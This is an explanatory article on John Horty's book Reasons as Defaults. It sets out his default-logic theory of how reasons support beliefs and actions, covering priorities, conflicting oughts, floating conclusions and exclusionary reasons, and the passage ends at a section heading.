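# John Horty's Reasons as Defaults: a theory of practical reasons built on default logic

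## How reasons support conclusions: the question and the basic logic

*Reasons as Defaults* (2012), John Horty's book spanning moral philosophy, epistemology and logic, examines how several reasons, some of them conflicting, together support an action or a belief. Horty, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, uses default logic, a formal logic that computer scientists devised for rules with exceptions. "Birds fly" is such a rule, or default. It allows a reasoner to conclude that a particular bird flies unless other information blocks that conclusion. On Horty's theory, defaults supply reasons, and default logic determines what those reasons support.

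The question leaves aside, among other things, what reasons are and which ones people have. Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, give an example. You have arranged to meet Emma for lunch, which gives you a reason to go. On the way you find your friend Max drowning in a canal, which gives you a reason to rescue him, but doing so would make you miss the lunch. You clearly ought to rescue Max. The standard formal theories, logic and decision theory, do not explain how the two reasons lead to that verdict, because neither uses the notion of a reason. Logic relates premises to conclusions, and decision theory ranks actions by their expected utility.

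### The weighing picture

Most philosophers who address the question say that reasons have weights and that the heavier side wins. Benjamin Franklin gave this idea its most literal form in a 1772 letter to the chemist Joseph Priestley. He proposed listing the considerations for and against a decision in two columns over several days, estimating their weights, and striking out reasons of equal weight on opposite sides, whether one against one or one against two. The remaining reasons settled the matter. Horty finds this too arithmetical. It requires weights that one can add and cancel, and hardly anyone could say how much two broken promises weigh compared with a life.

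The philosopher John Broome keeps the idea of weighing reasons but doesn't assume that their weights are added together. In this looser version, the reasons on each side have weights of some sort, the weights combine somehow, and one ought to act if the side in favour is heavier. Horty objects that this leaves the original question unanswered, because Broome does not say what the weights are or how they combine.

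Nair and Horty add a difficulty about order. Reasons need weighing only when the options are incompatible, and whether they are incompatible may itself depend on reasons. For example, someone may tell you that a taxi could get you to lunch after the rescue, but that person may often be wrong. You have to settle whether you can do both before you weigh one against the other. It would be wishful thinking to decide that you ought to do both and then infer that both must be possible. A reason can also stop counting without being outweighed, as when a witness turns out to be unreliable. These points count against treating the comparison of strengths as the whole mechanism, but not against calling some reasons stronger than others. Horty keeps that comparison, as a bare ordering.

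### Default theories and scenarios

Horty's logic is based on the default logic that the computer scientist Raymond Reiter published in 1980 and on research, some of it Horty's own, into inheritance networks. These are diagrams in which members of a class inherit its properties unless there is an exception. Horty developed the logic in *Defaults with priorities* (2007) and applied it to moral philosophy in an article of the same year, *Reasons as Defaults*. The later book has the same title as that article and includes much of the material from both papers.

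A default theory consists of a set W of facts the reasoner takes as established, a set D of default rules, and a priority ordering on those rules. A rule A → B allows the reasoner to conclude B, or recommends doing B, once A is established and nothing interferes. The ordering δ1 < δ2 means that δ2 is stronger. In his lecture slides, *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, Horty names several sources of priority. A rule about penguins outranks a rule about birds because it is more specific, a reliable witness outranks an unreliable one, and a colonel outranks a major. Reasoners can also work out priorities, but the basic logic takes them as given.

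No default is stronger than itself, and the ordering is transitive, so if δ3 outranks δ2 and δ2 outranks δ1, then δ3 outranks δ1. The ordering need not rank every pair of defaults. According to Andersen and Rendsvig's *Believing in Default Rules*, Horty allows this because some defaults are incommensurable and others are equally strong.

The arrow → marks a default, while ⊃ stands for the ordinary "if … then" of logic. A statement of the form A ⊃ B is true or false and has no exceptions. If it is true and B is false, then A is also false. A default does not allow this inference, so someone who learns that an animal cannot fly may not use the default "bird → flies" to conclude that it is not a bird.

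A scenario is any set of defaults that a reasoner has accepted. Most scenarios are bad ones, and the logic has to pick out those on which an ideal reasoner could settle. Horty does this with four notions, each relative to a scenario S:

- A default is *triggered* in S when its premise follows from W together with the conclusions of the defaults in S.
- It is *conflicted* in S when the negation of its conclusion follows from that same material.
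- It is *defeated* in S when some stronger default, also triggered in S, has a conclusion that together with W entails the negation of its own.
- It is *binding* in S when it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

The third clause needs to include W because it is the facts about time and distance, not logic alone, that prevent you from both meeting Emma and rescuing Max. Horty leaves W out of the clause in the slides, and on that wording the reason to rescue Max would not defeat the reason to go to lunch, however much stronger it was. The book's definition, as Andersen and Rendsvig restate it, includes W.

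Horty calls a scenario *stable* if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding in it, so a reasoner who accepts it has no defaults to add or drop. To a first approximation, a *proper* scenario is a stable one. Everything that follows from W and the conclusions of a proper scenario forms an *extension*, a set of conclusions the reasoner can settle on.

### Tweety

The standard test case is Tweety. The facts are that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins are birds. Default δ1 is "bird → flies", default δ2 is "penguin → does not fly", and δ2 is stronger. Two defaults allow four possible scenarios, and both defaults are triggered in all four because their premises follow from the facts alone.

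| Scenario | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ (nothing accepted) | none | δ1 | δ2 | no |
| {δ1} | δ2 | δ1 | none | no |
| {δ2} | δ1 | δ1 | δ2 | yes |
| {δ1, δ2} | δ1, δ2 | δ1 | none | no |

A reasoner who accepts neither rule overlooks δ2, which is binding. One who accepts only δ1 relies on a rule that a stronger triggered rule defeats. Accepting both yields a contradiction, from which everything follows, including the negation of each rule's conclusion. The only remaining option is {δ2}, whose extension contains the two given facts along with the conclusions that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety does not fly.

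If the reasoner knows only that Tweety is a bird, and not that Tweety is a penguin, then δ2 is not triggered, {δ1} is the proper scenario, and the reasoner concludes that Tweety flies. Adding the fact that Tweety is a penguin removes that conclusion. Logics like Horty's are called nonmonotonic because new premises can remove a conclusion, which never happens in classical logic.

### What counts as a reason

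Horty identifies reasons with the premises of triggered defaults. The reason to think that Tweety cannot fly is that Tweety is a penguin, and the rule "penguin → does not fly" makes that fact a reason. This fits the way people talk. In Nair and Horty's example, someone explaining the belief that raccoons have been in the back yard would point to the broken-into garbage and the tracks, and would not normally recite a rule about tracks. The theory also needs to distinguish reasons from rules because a rule provides a reason only when it is triggered. A reasoner looking at a sparrow still has the rule about penguins, but it would be odd to say that there is some reason to think the sparrow cannot fly. John Pollock, whose theory of defeasible reasoning is the nearest rival to Horty's, used "reason" for both rules and their premises, which Nair and Horty think causes some confusion.

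The definition requires only that a default be triggered, not that it be binding. In the penguin case both defaults are triggered, so the fact that Tweety is a bird is still a reason to think that Tweety flies, though a defeated one. Horty reserves the phrase "good reasons" for the premises of binding defaults. Thomason's (2012) review, also titled *Reasons as Defaults*, describes reasons more narrowly, as "the premises of used defaults". Under that description, a defeated reason would no longer count as a reason, and the account would lose the everyday thought that there was something to be said on the other side.

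### Two proper scenarios

Priorities settled the Tweety case, but they don't settle another standard example. Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. One default leads from "Quaker" to "pacifist", and another leads from "Republican" to "not a pacifist". Both are triggered, and neither is defeated because neither has priority over the other.

The empty scenario fails because both defaults are binding in it, and accepting both produces a contradiction. Once a reasoner accepts either the Quaker or the Republican default, the other is conflicted. Each default on its own therefore makes a stable scenario, and the theory has two extensions, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he is not. The reasoner can pick one extension, give some credence to any conclusion that appears in at least one, or accept only the conclusions that appear in both. When the reasons are practical,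 these policies lead to rival accounts of what one ought to do.

### Conclusions that support themselves

So far, stable and proper scenarios have coincided, but the rule A → A produces a scenario that is stable and not proper. Suppose this is the only default and there are no facts. A reasoner who has accepted the default believes A, so the default is triggered, and nothing conflicts with it or defeats it. The scenario is therefore stable, even though the reasoner's only ground for believing A is A itself. If A is "the bank is sound", the reasoner believes the bank is sound only because they already believe it.

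Horty fixes this in an appendix to the book by requiring that a reasoner be able to build a proper scenario in stages, starting with no defaults. To test a candidate scenario S, let stage 0 be empty, and let each later stage consist of the defaults that are triggered by the facts and the previous stage's conclusions and are neither conflicted nor defeated in S. S is proper if the stages together add up to exactly S. In the bank example, there are no facts and stage 0 supplies no conclusions, so nothing ever triggers A → A. The candidate containing it fails, and only the empty scenario is proper. If instead we start from the fact that Eric says Tweety is a bird, a default about Eric's word gives "bird" at the first stage, and the default about birds gives "flies" at the second.

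Parent (2011), in *Moral particularism in the light of deontic logic*, points out that this only looks like an ordinary step-by-step construction. Triggering depends on the previous stage, but conflict and defeat depend on the whole of S, the scenario being constructed. The reasoner therefore has to guess S first and then check that it can be reached. Horty proves that every scenario that passes the new test is also stable, so the test can rule out stable scenarios but cannot add any.

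The stages follow the order in which defaults are triggered, not their rank, and the results are not always welcome. Suppose a captain orders the heating on, a major orders the window kept shut, and a colonel orders the window opened whenever the heating is on. The colonel outranks the major, who outranks the captain. The only proper scenario contains the captain's order and the colonel's. The captain's order is the weakest, but it comes first and triggers the colonel's, which defeats the major's, so the heating is on and the window is open. A soldier might prefer to leave the heating off and the window shut, which would disobey only the captain. The definition rules this out, because in that scenario the captain's order is triggered and nothing the soldier has accepted opposes it.

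### Theories with no proper scenario

Some default theories leave the reasoner with no acceptable scenario. Suppose there are no facts and two defaults, δ1 (⊤ → A) and δ2 (A → ¬A), with δ2 the stronger. Here ⊤ is any trivially true statement, so δ1 is always triggered. If the reasoner accepts neither default, δ1 is binding and should be accepted. Accepting only δ1 gives A, which triggers δ2, and δ2 defeats δ1. The reasoner can't accept only δ2, because without δ1 there is no A to trigger it. Accepting both gives a contradiction.

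The priority prevents this example from having a proper scenario. Without it, δ1 alone would be one, because δ2 would be conflicted and could not defeat anything. Andersen and Rendsvig cite two results from the book that agree with this. When no default outranks another, Horty's extensions are exactly those of Reiter's logic. When there are priorities and finitely many defaults, every Horty extension is still a Reiter extension. So in finite cases priorities can rule out Reiter's extensions but cannot add new ones, and in this example they rule out all of them.

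Horty lists three ways to respond. One could restrict the form of the rules to ban vicious cycles. One could widen the definition of a proper scenario with tools from the theory of truth, where sentences such as "this sentence is false" cause similar trouble. Or one could accept that some theories have no extensions, which he calls benign for anyone who accepts only what every extension contains. That seems generous, because if there are no extensions, every statement is trivially in all of them, and the policy, read literally, accepts every statement. The theory would then behave like an inconsistent set of premises in classical logic, which is tolerable as a warning that something has gone wrong but useless as advice. Andersen and Rendsvig note that the book discusses missing extensions without settling on a solution. Their own variant always delivers a consistent set of beliefs if the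 facts are consistent. Applied to this pair of rules, it yields A, so the weaker rule prevails.

### Defeat by several defaults together

The simple definition of defeat looks for one stronger default that opposes a weaker one. Sometimes it takes two. Suppose a junior colleague asks you to invite Bob to a dinner. One senior colleague asks you to invite Ann, and another, of equal standing, asks you not to invite both. Write A for inviting Ann and B for inviting Bob:

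- δ1 is ⊤ → B,
- δ2 is ⊤ → A,
- δ3 is ⊤ → (A ⊃ ¬B),

with δ1 weaker than each of the others. Inviting Ann does not by itself exclude Bob, and neither does the ban on inviting both. Hence neither δ2 nor δ3 defeats δ1 on the simple definition, and the priorities have no effect. Three scenarios are stable: {δ1, δ2}, in which you invite both and ignore the ban; {δ1, δ3}, in which you invite Bob alone; and {δ2, δ3}, in which you invite Ann alone. The first two each disregard a senior colleague to please the junior one. It is hard to see what the priorities are for if they do not exclude that.

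*Defaults with priorities* contains a stricter account, which Parent restates. It replaces the single stronger default with a set. A default δ is defeated in a scenario S when the reasoner could add to S a set D′ of triggered defaults, all stronger than δ, and consistently reach the negation of δ's conclusion. The reasoner may first drop a set S′ of defaults from S, provided that each is weaker than every member of D′. Formally, the facts W and the conclusions of (S − S′) ∪ D′ must be consistent and must entail the negation of δ's conclusion.

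The scenario {δ1, δ2} is the dinner with both guests. Adding the incoming set {δ2, δ3} without giving anything up would produce a contradiction, since you cannot invite both guests and obey the ban. But δ1 is weaker than both incoming defaults, so the reasoner may give it up. That leaves A and A ⊃ ¬B, which are consistent and entail ¬B. So δ1 is defeated, and {δ1, δ2} is not proper. The same incoming set defeats δ1 in {δ1, δ3}, so that scenario is not proper either. No default outranks either member of {δ2, δ3}, so neither is defeated. This is now the only proper scenario, and in it you invite Ann.

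The permission to give up defaults has to be limited by rank. Otherwise, a reasoner could discard a strong default to make room for weaker ones and count the result as a defeat. The consistency requirement has a similar purpose. A contradictory set entails the negation of anything, so it would defeat every default ranked below it.

Chapter 8 adopts this definition. Andersen and Rendsvig's restatement of it matches Parent's version of the 2007 definition condition for condition, so the chapter replaces the simple definition from the book's first chapter with the earlier, more complicated one. The definitions of a binding default and of the stages then use the new clause for defeat. For most of the book, however, Horty keeps the simple definition as the official one, because it is "adequate for a wide variety of ordinary examples". Thomason thinks that postponing the complications helps make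 the logic easy to state. The two definitions give the same answer in cases like Tweety's, where a single stronger default opposes a single weaker one.

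## What one ought to do when reasons conflict

When a theory has one proper scenario, as in the choice between Max and Emma, one ought to do what its extension supports. Reasons of equal or incomparable strength can produce several extensions, as in the Nixon example, and one then needs a further rule to determine what one ought to do. Horty develops two such rules, each meant to capture a different intuition about moral conflicts.

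### Two accounts of ought

Suppose you have promised to dine with Clara tonight and, forgetting this, have promised Daniel the same. Neither promise outranks the other and you can keep only one. Write C for dining with Clara and D for dining with Daniel. The facts are the two promises and ¬(C ∧ D), and there are two defaults:

- δ1 is "you promised Clara → C",
- δ2 is "you promised Daniel → D".

The promises trigger both defaults, and the proper scenarios are {δ1} and {δ2}. The extension of {δ1} contains C and therefore, given the facts, ¬D. The extension of {δ2} contains D and ¬C.

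On the conflict account, P ought to be if at least one extension contains P. You therefore ought to dine with Clara, and you ought to dine with Daniel. You also ought not to dine with Clara, since the extension of {δ2} contains ¬C. This is a moral conflict in the strict sense, in which a statement and its negation both ought to be true.

On the disjunctive account, P ought to be the case only if every extension contains P. Neither C nor D is in every extension, but C ∨ D is, so you ought to dine with one or the other and may choose which. Moral conflicts cannot arise on this account if the facts are consistent and the theory has at least one extension, because no consistent extension contains both P and ¬P.

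The conflict account would make a poor rule for beliefs. In the slides, Horty calls it "crazy" to believe whatever some extension contains, since one would then believe both that Nixon was a pacifist and that he was not. *Skepticism and floating conclusions* (Horty 2002) considers a milder rule, on which there is good reason to believe each claim. Horty objects that this avoids the question of what to conclude. He limits the objection to beliefs, but someone with two dinners to attend might raise much the same objection to the conflict account, which gives them two oughts they can't both satisfy. The disjunctive account at least gives them an instruction they can follow fully.

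Both the conflict account and the disjunctive account can explain why you owe Daniel an apology after dining with Clara. On the conflict account, you failed to do something you ought to have done. The promise to Daniel is a reason on both accounts, because it is the premise of a triggered default. A defender of the disjunctive account can therefore say that you apologise for not acting on that reason, even though you did everything required of you.

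Both accounts oddly imply that if you have made two incompatible promises, you ought to have made them, because extensions contain the established facts. Anyone using either definition for advice has to set aside whatever is already settled.

### Agglomeration

The best-known logical objection to the possibility of moral conflicts uses the principle of agglomeration, that if you ought to do A and you ought to do B, then you ought to do both. Applied to the two promises, the principle implies that you ought to dine with Clara and with Daniel. If ought implies can, then you can do so. But you can't, so the objector concludes that the two ought claims were never both true.

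The conflict account blocks the argument at its first step. C ∧ D is an ought only if a single extension contains it, and none does, because C comes from one extension and D from the other. The account is still compatible with the principle that ought implies can for each individual ought, since each belongs to a consistent extension.

Giving up agglomeration altogether would be a problem, because people rely on it. Nair and Horty describe Smith, whose country requires its citizens to join the military or perform alternative service, and whose religion forbids joining the military. Smith ought to perform alternative service, and the natural explanation is that the two requirements combine into one, which entails that he do so. This suggests keeping a weaker principle that combines oughts only when they are consistent.

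The weaker principle also fails when oughts conflict. Suppose you ought to meet Sam for a drink and also ought not to. Meeting Sam entails meeting Sam or throwing Sam into a canal, so if we ought to do whatever our oughts entail, you ought to meet Sam or throw Sam into a canal. That is consistent with not meeting Sam, so by the weaker principle you ought to meet Sam or throw Sam into a canal, and not meet Sam. This entails throwing Sam into a canal, so you ought to do that too. Nair and Horty note that a familiar reaction to such results is to deny that oughts can conflict.

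The conflict account gives the right answer in both cases. Smith's two requirements are compatible, so one extension contains them both, along with the conclusion that Smith performs alternative service. In Sam's case, one extension contains "meet Sam", and hence "meet Sam or throw Sam into a canal", while the other contains "do not meet Sam". No extension contains both the disjunction and "do not meet Sam", which together would imply "throw Sam into a canal". A drawback of the account is that one cannot tell from a list of oughts alone which of them combine. One also has to know which reasons produced them and whether those reasons fit together in a single scenario.

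The conflict account descends from a logic that Bas van Fraassen sketched in his 1973 paper *Values and the heart's command*. Each possible outcome has a score, which is the set of imperatives in force that it fulfils. A ought to be the case if some outcome in which A holds has a score that is not contained in the score of any outcome without A. Take the imperatives "dine with Clara" and "dine with Daniel". An evening with Clara fulfils the first, and no evening without Clara does, so you ought to dine with Clara. The same goes for Daniel. But no possible evening includes both, so it is not the case that you ought to dine with both. Horty had shown in 1994 that default logic yields a corresponding logic when its conclusions are read as oughts. Defaults add priorities, as well as premises that allow a requirement to apply only in some circumstances.

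### Can final verdicts conflict?

Many philosophers accept that promises and duties can conflict but deny that the conflict can remain once everything has been considered. Philippa Foot, whose views Horty criticises, held that what one ought to do, all things considered, is the morally best thing to do. Two incompatible actions cannot both be the best, so on this view a conflict between all-things-considered oughts makes no sense.

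The argument depends on what "best" means. Since some reasons may be unranked, a reasoner can consider everything and still find no option that ranks above all the others. If the best option must outrank all the rest, neither dinner is best, and Foot's definition yields no ought to dine with Clara and none to dine with Daniel. If an option is best when nothing outranks it, both dinners are best and the oughts conflict. So the objection rules out conflicts only on the stricter meaning. Thomason finds Horty's replies to the objections convincing and regards both accounts as viable. That makes moral conflicts coherent, but whether anyone ever faces one depends on whether moral reasons are sometimes unranked, which logic cannot settle.

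David Brink's view is close to the disjunctive account. He denies that all-things-considered obligations can conflict and holds that, when two equally strong obligations compete, the agent's obligation is to fulfil one or the other. Horty builds a formal model of this view and shows that it does not give the desired conclusions in certain cases. Thomason singles out this discussion as evidence of what the logic contributes to moral philosophy. He thinks the problem would have been nearly impossible to find without two formal models to compare, because the discrepancy appears when one tries to prove them equivalent and fails.

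Suppose you have made three promises, none of which outranks another, and you can keep any two but not all three. No two of the promises conflict, so a rule that checks only for conflicts between pairs of obligations would wrongly require you to keep all three. A rule that requires you to keep only one is too weak. The disjunctive account correctly requires you to keep at least two, because this is common to all three extensions, each of which contains a different pair.

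### Floating conclusions

Both extensions in the dinner case support "Clara or Daniel", but for different reasons. David Makinson and Karl Schlechta called statements supported by conflicting arguments in this way floating conclusions. The disjunctive account accepts every floating conclusion, and so does the corresponding rule for beliefs, which is to believe whatever every extension contains. Horty doubts that one should always accept them, and his main example concerns a yacht.

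Your parents have $500,000 each, and both are certain to die within a month. You can reserve a yacht with a large deposit, which you will lose unless you inherit at least one parent's money in time to pay the balance. Your brother writes that he will inherit Father's money and you will inherit Mother's. Your sister writes that she will inherit Mother's money and you will inherit Father's. Neither has ever been known to be wrong. You cannot check with anyone, because the wills are sealed, your parents are in a coma, and your brother and sister are trekking in the Andes.

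Let F mean that you inherit your father's money and M that you inherit your mother's. One default leads from your brother's letter to ¬F ∧ M, and another leads from your sister's letter to F ∧ ¬M. These conclusions are incompatible, so there are two extensions. Both contain F ∨ M, so if you believe whatever every extension contains, you will believe F ∨ M and pay the deposit.

Horty would not. One of the letters must be wrong, so it is easy to imagine that both are. Father might leave everything to your brother and Mother everything to your sister, and you would get nothing. Most people he has asked about the example share his suspicion, though he admits he has not done a formal survey.

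Horty also gives an argument that depends less on how many people share his intuition. Suppose only your brother's letter has arrived. It is reasonable to rely on it, as you would rely on a bank officer's word that a payment has gone through. Then your sister's letter arrives. If you are now any less confident of inheriting, a floating conclusion is less secure than the same conclusion supported by a single, unopposed argument. A cautious reasoner can then coherently accept the conclusion when it has that support and reject it when it is floating, though other reasoners may accept it in both cases.

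Makinson and Schlechta share with Matthew Ginsberg the standard view that a logic is defective if it misses floating conclusions. Ginsberg's example was again Nixon, who would be a dove as a Quaker and a hawk as a Republican. Hawks and doves are both politically extreme, so Nixon must be extreme either way. Horty replies that someone who is both a Quaker and a Republican might well end up with moderate views. He suspects that the standard view is appealing because it resembles a valid form of argument: B or C is true, each implies A, so A is true. Applying this form to extensions requires assuming that one of them is correct, which a sceptic need not do.

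Horty considers two objections to the yacht example. One is that each letter contains two claims, which should be represented by separate defaults. There would then be four extensions, including one in which you inherit nothing, so F ∨ M would no longer be in all of them. Horty calls this "wishful formalization", because it adjusts the premises to get the desired result. The other objection is that the example works only because the deposit is large, since many people would risk one dollar on the same evidence. Horty finds this intriguing but points out that it would require a logic for grading how well premises support a conclusion, whereas logics are traditionally used to determine only whether it follows.

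A reasoner who wants to avoid floating conclusions can accept only the arguments that all the extensions share and the conclusions those arguments support. The scenarios in the yacht case have no default in common, so you could conclude only that your brother and sister wrote what they did. This policy works badly for the dinners. {δ1} and {δ2} have no default in common either, so you would have no obligation to dine with anyone, although either promise alone would have created one. The cases differ because your sister's letter gives you reason to doubt your brother's, whereas a promise to Daniel doesn't discredit a promise to Clara. Horty's doubts about the yacht are therefore no reason to give up the disjunctive ought.

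### Which floating conclusions to accept

Some floating conclusions about matters of fact also look acceptable. The computer scientist Henry Prakken, in *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning*, gives the example of Brygt Rykkje, who was born in Holland and has a Norwegian name. His birthplace suggests that he is Dutch, but his name suggests that he is Norwegian. Both Dutch people and Norwegians tend to like ice skating, so he probably likes it too. Horty agrees that "here we do like the floating conclusion".

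Prakken thinks the yacht example leaves something out. When one witness says that the suspect stabbed the victim and another says that the suspect shot the victim, the contradiction is itself a reason to stop trusting both. If we add that rule to the example, neither statement supports anything, so no floating conclusion arises. The example is then no objection to the general principle, because the original description of the case was incomplete. Statistical rules about names and birthplaces are different, because a conflict over one man does not discredit the samples they are based on.

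Schuster, Broersen and Prakken (2023), in *On Floating Conclusions*, object that this does not explain why some cases contain a hidden rule and others do not. They propose accepting a floating conclusion by default, unless the conflict discredits the sources, as it does with the letters about the wills, or there is a plausible middle possibility from which the conclusion does not follow.

Two of Horty's cases illustrate the middle possibility. Mary works in Vancouver and her spouse lives in Toronto. People tend to live where they work and also where their spouse lives, so Mary probably lives in one city or the other. Carol works in College Park, Maryland, and her spouse works in Alexandria, Virginia. The same reasoning puts Carol in one of those two places, but she could easily live in Washington, between them. The defaults have the same form in both cases, so a test that accepts the conclusion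 about Mary and rejects the one about Carol must use geography as well as form.

Schuster and colleagues checked their proposal against ten examples, but they sorted these by informally asking people, mostly academics. They also describe a practical case in which the answer depends on the legal system. The police find stolen jewellery in a man's car, and he must have committed one of two crimes, stealing it or buying stolen goods. German courts may convict him of the lesser offence, while Dutch courts may not convict him without evidence of which crime he committed.

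Horty leaves open how to tell acceptable floating conclusions from the rest. In a passage of the book that Schuster and colleagues quote, he suggests that floating conclusions may be acceptable in general, and that the yacht case has structural features "not yet captured in our formal representations". If one of those features is that each letter discredits the other, the basic logic cannot express it, because a default can oppose another's conclusion but cannot stop the other from providing a reason.

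## Reasoning about priorities and excluding reasons

In the basic logic, someone has to state in advance that the rule about penguins outranks the rule about birds. In practice, people argue about such rankings. Nair and Horty imagine that Susan, a meteorologist, tells you it will rain, while Eric, a passer-by, tells you it won't. You would trust Susan and, if challenged, give reasons for thinking her more reliable on the weather. Those reasons might need further support. Pollock's theory leaves this out because it treats the strength of a reason as fixed. Horty's later version of the logic lets reasoners use defaults to decide whom to believe as well as to predict the weather.

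### Priorities as conclusions

Horty now lets the names of defaults, such as δ1 and δ2, appear in sentences of the theory's language. "δ1 < δ2" becomes an ordinary sentence, which can be an established fact or the conclusion of a default. A theory therefore needs only the facts W and the defaults D, with no separate priority ordering. W also includes two axioms for the new sentences. Priority is transitive, and if one default outranks another, the second does not outrank the first, so opposite rankings of the same two defaults contradict each other.

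Each scenario S now determines its own priority ordering of the defaults. One default outranks another in S if W and the conclusions of the defaults in S together entail the statement that it does. S is proper if it meets the earlier definition of a proper scenario when this ordering is held fixed.

The priorities determine which defaults to accept, and the accepted defaults determine the priorities. This circularity isn't vicious, because a reasoner doesn't have to know the priorities before examining any scenario. The reasoner picks a candidate scenario, works out the priority ordering it implies, and checks whether the scenario is proper under that ordering. If it isn't, the reasoner rejects it and tries another.

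A default also cannot defeat a conflicting default just by implying its own higher priority. Suppose Eric says it will stay dry and adds that you should believe him over Susan, and nothing else ranks the two speakers. There is a proper scenario in which you accept everything Eric says, but there is also one in which you accept Susan's forecast, because without Eric's statement nothing implies that he outranks her. You can therefore accept either forecast, just as you could if Eric had not mentioned his own reliability.

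The technique comes from research on artificial intelligence and law. Nair and Horty trace it to Thomas Gordon's 1993 analysis of legal reasoning, which Gerhard Brewka refined, as did Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor. In *Reasoning About Priorities in Default Logic* (1994), Brewka objected that existing systems either required their builders to state every relevant priority or based priorities only on specificity. His method first builds Reiter's extensions without using priorities. It then keeps only the extensions that a reasoner could reach under at least one ordering compatible with the priority statements they contain. Horty's test is similar, but it uses exactly the ordering that a scenario implies.

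### Nixon's advisers

Horty extends the Nixon example to show how this works. Nixon, a Quaker and a Republican, is wondering whether to be a pacifist. An elder of his church tells him to give more weight to his religion, and a party official tells him to give more weight to his politics. There are four defaults:

- δ1 is "Quaker → pacifist",
- δ2 is "Republican → not a pacifist",
- δ3, the elder's advice, is ⊤ → (δ2 < δ1),
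- δ4, the official's advice, is ⊤ → (δ1 < δ2).

Nixon has to choose between δ1 and δ2, and between δ3 and δ4, but only two of the four combinations, {δ1, δ3} and {δ2, δ4}, are proper scenarios. If he accepted the elder's ranking and still followed the Republican default, he would be relying on a default that a stronger triggered one defeats. The same is true if he accepts the official's ranking and follows the Quaker default. The advice rules out answers that don't fit the ranking he accepts, but it doesn't settle whether he should be a pacifist.

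Now Nixon's father tells him to prefer the elder's advice to the official's. This instruction is the default δ5, ⊤ → (δ4 < δ3). No other default conflicts with it, so every proper scenario contains it. It makes δ3 stronger than δ4, and because those two support opposite rankings, δ3 defeats δ4. The only proper scenario is {δ1, δ3, δ5}, and Nixon concludes that he should be a pacifist. His father has settled the question without mentioning pacifism or comparing religion with politics. If his mother gave the opposite advice about the two advisers, and nothing ranked one parent above the other, there would again be two proper scenarios.

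Legal disputes can have the same structure. *A Legal Reasoning Example* (Brewka 1996) adapts a case of Gordon's about a woman who has a security interest in a ship, meaning that the ship is collateral for a debt. She possesses the ship and wants to know whether her interest is "perfected", which would protect it against other creditors. Possession is enough under the Uniform Commercial Code, but the Ship Mortgage Act requires her to file a financing statement, which she hasn't done. The principle that later law prevails favours the Code, which is newer, while the principle that higher law prevails favours the Act, which is federal. The two laws block each other, and so do the two principles, until someone ranks the principles.

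### Undercutting and exclusion

So far, one default has defeated another only by supporting a contrary conclusion, but reasons can also fail in another way. If an object looks red to you but a reliable friend says that it isn't, the friend's report is a reason to think that it isn't red. Suppose instead you learn that you have taken a drug that makes everything look red. You can then no longer tell the object's colour by looking, but you have no reason to think that it is some other colour.

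Pollock distinguished rebutting defeaters from undercutting defeaters. If P is a reason to believe Q, a rebutting defeater is a reason to deny Q, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to deny that P wouldn't be true unless Q were true. *Justification and Defeat* (Pollock 1994) illustrates undercutting with an object under red lights. The object may look red without being red, so its looking red no longer supports the conclusion that it is.

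The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described something similar in reasoning about what to do. *Exclusionary Reasons and the Balancing View of Ought* (Kiesewetter, 2024) quotes Raz's example of Colin, who has promised his wife to consider only their son's interests in decisions about the boy's education. Colin is deciding whether to send him to a private school. If he does, he won't be able to leave his job to write a book, and his choice will influence other parents, some of whom could hardly afford the fees. The promise requires Colin to disregard both considerations but does not itself favour either school. Raz calls it an exclusionary reason, a second-order reason not to act for certain other reasons.

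Nair and Horty take an exclusionary reason to be simply an undercutting defeater in practical reasoning. Adams's *In defense of exclusionary reasons* argues that the two are different, and the examples do differ in one respect. The drug breaks the connection between how the object looks and what colour it is, but Colin's promise doesn't change the fact that the school would keep him from writing his book.

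Raz's definition also concerns the reasons for which Colin acts. Even if Colin chose the right school, he would break his promise if he chose it for the sake of his book. Horty's logic can't express this, because it covers what reasons support but not people's motives. Philosophers also disagree about what Colin ought to do. Kiesewetter supposes that, because of the book, all Colin's reasons together favour the state school, while the reasons that remain after exclusion favour the private one. On both a common reading of Raz and Horty's theory, Colin ought to choose the private school. Kiesewetter instead defends the view that one ought to do what all one's reasons together support.

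### How to exclude a default

Pollock treats undercutting as a separate form of defeat, whereas Horty keeps a single form of defeat and changes the definition of "triggered". He adds a predicate, Out, where Out(δ1) means that the default δ1 is excluded. A default is excluded in a scenario if its Out statement follows from the facts and the scenario's conclusions. An excluded default can't be triggered, even if its premise is established, so that premise is not a reason at all.

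The example of the red object needs four defaults:

- δ1 is "looks red → red",
- δ2 is "friend says it is not red → not red",
- δ3 is "took the drug → Out(δ1)",
- δ4 is "took the antidote → Out(δ3)".

Here δ2 and δ3 are both stronger than δ1, and δ4 is stronger than δ3. The object looks red in every row of the table.

| What else you know | Proper scenario | Colour you conclude | Is its looking red a reason? |
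|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | {δ1} | red | yes |
| your friend says it is not red | {δ2} | not red | yes, but a defeated one |
| you took the drug | {δ3} | none | no |
| you took the drug and the antidote | {δ1, δ4} | red | yes |

Horty treats a simplified version of Colin's case in the same way. One default supports sending Colin's son to the school because it provides a good education. Another supports not sending him because doing so would harm public education. The promise supplies a general rule that excludes any default unconnected with the boy's welfare. This rule excludes the second default, so Colin sends his son to the school. He does so even if the second default is stronger, because an excluded default isn't triggered and so can't defeat anything.

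Because Out statements are ordinary conclusions, people can argue about them. In an example from Nair and Horty, Eric says that Tweety is a bird and Rachael says that Eric is unreliable. Susan could restore Eric's statement as a reason in two ways. She could say that Rachael is unreliable, which would exclude Rachael's statement as a reason to distrust Eric. Or, if she is more reliable than Rachael, she could say that Eric is reliable, which would defeat Rachael's statement in the ordinary way.

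The predicate can also represent Prakken's view of the yacht example, through a default that excludes both letters when they contradict each other. But Horty's theory can't handle some cases. If Eric says that he is unreliable, his statement triggers a default whose conclusion excludes that same default. A reasoner who hasn't accepted the default ought to accept it, but once accepted it is no longer triggered, so there is no proper scenario. Nair and Horty acknowledge that Pollock's theory covers this case and Horty's doesn't. *Variable Priorities and Exclusionary Reasons in Input/Output Logic* (2018) compares Horty's system with one by Jörg Hansen and another by Xavier Parent and Leendert van der Torre. Of the three, only Horty's covers both how strong reasons are and which ones to consider.

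### Why Horty gave up the threshold

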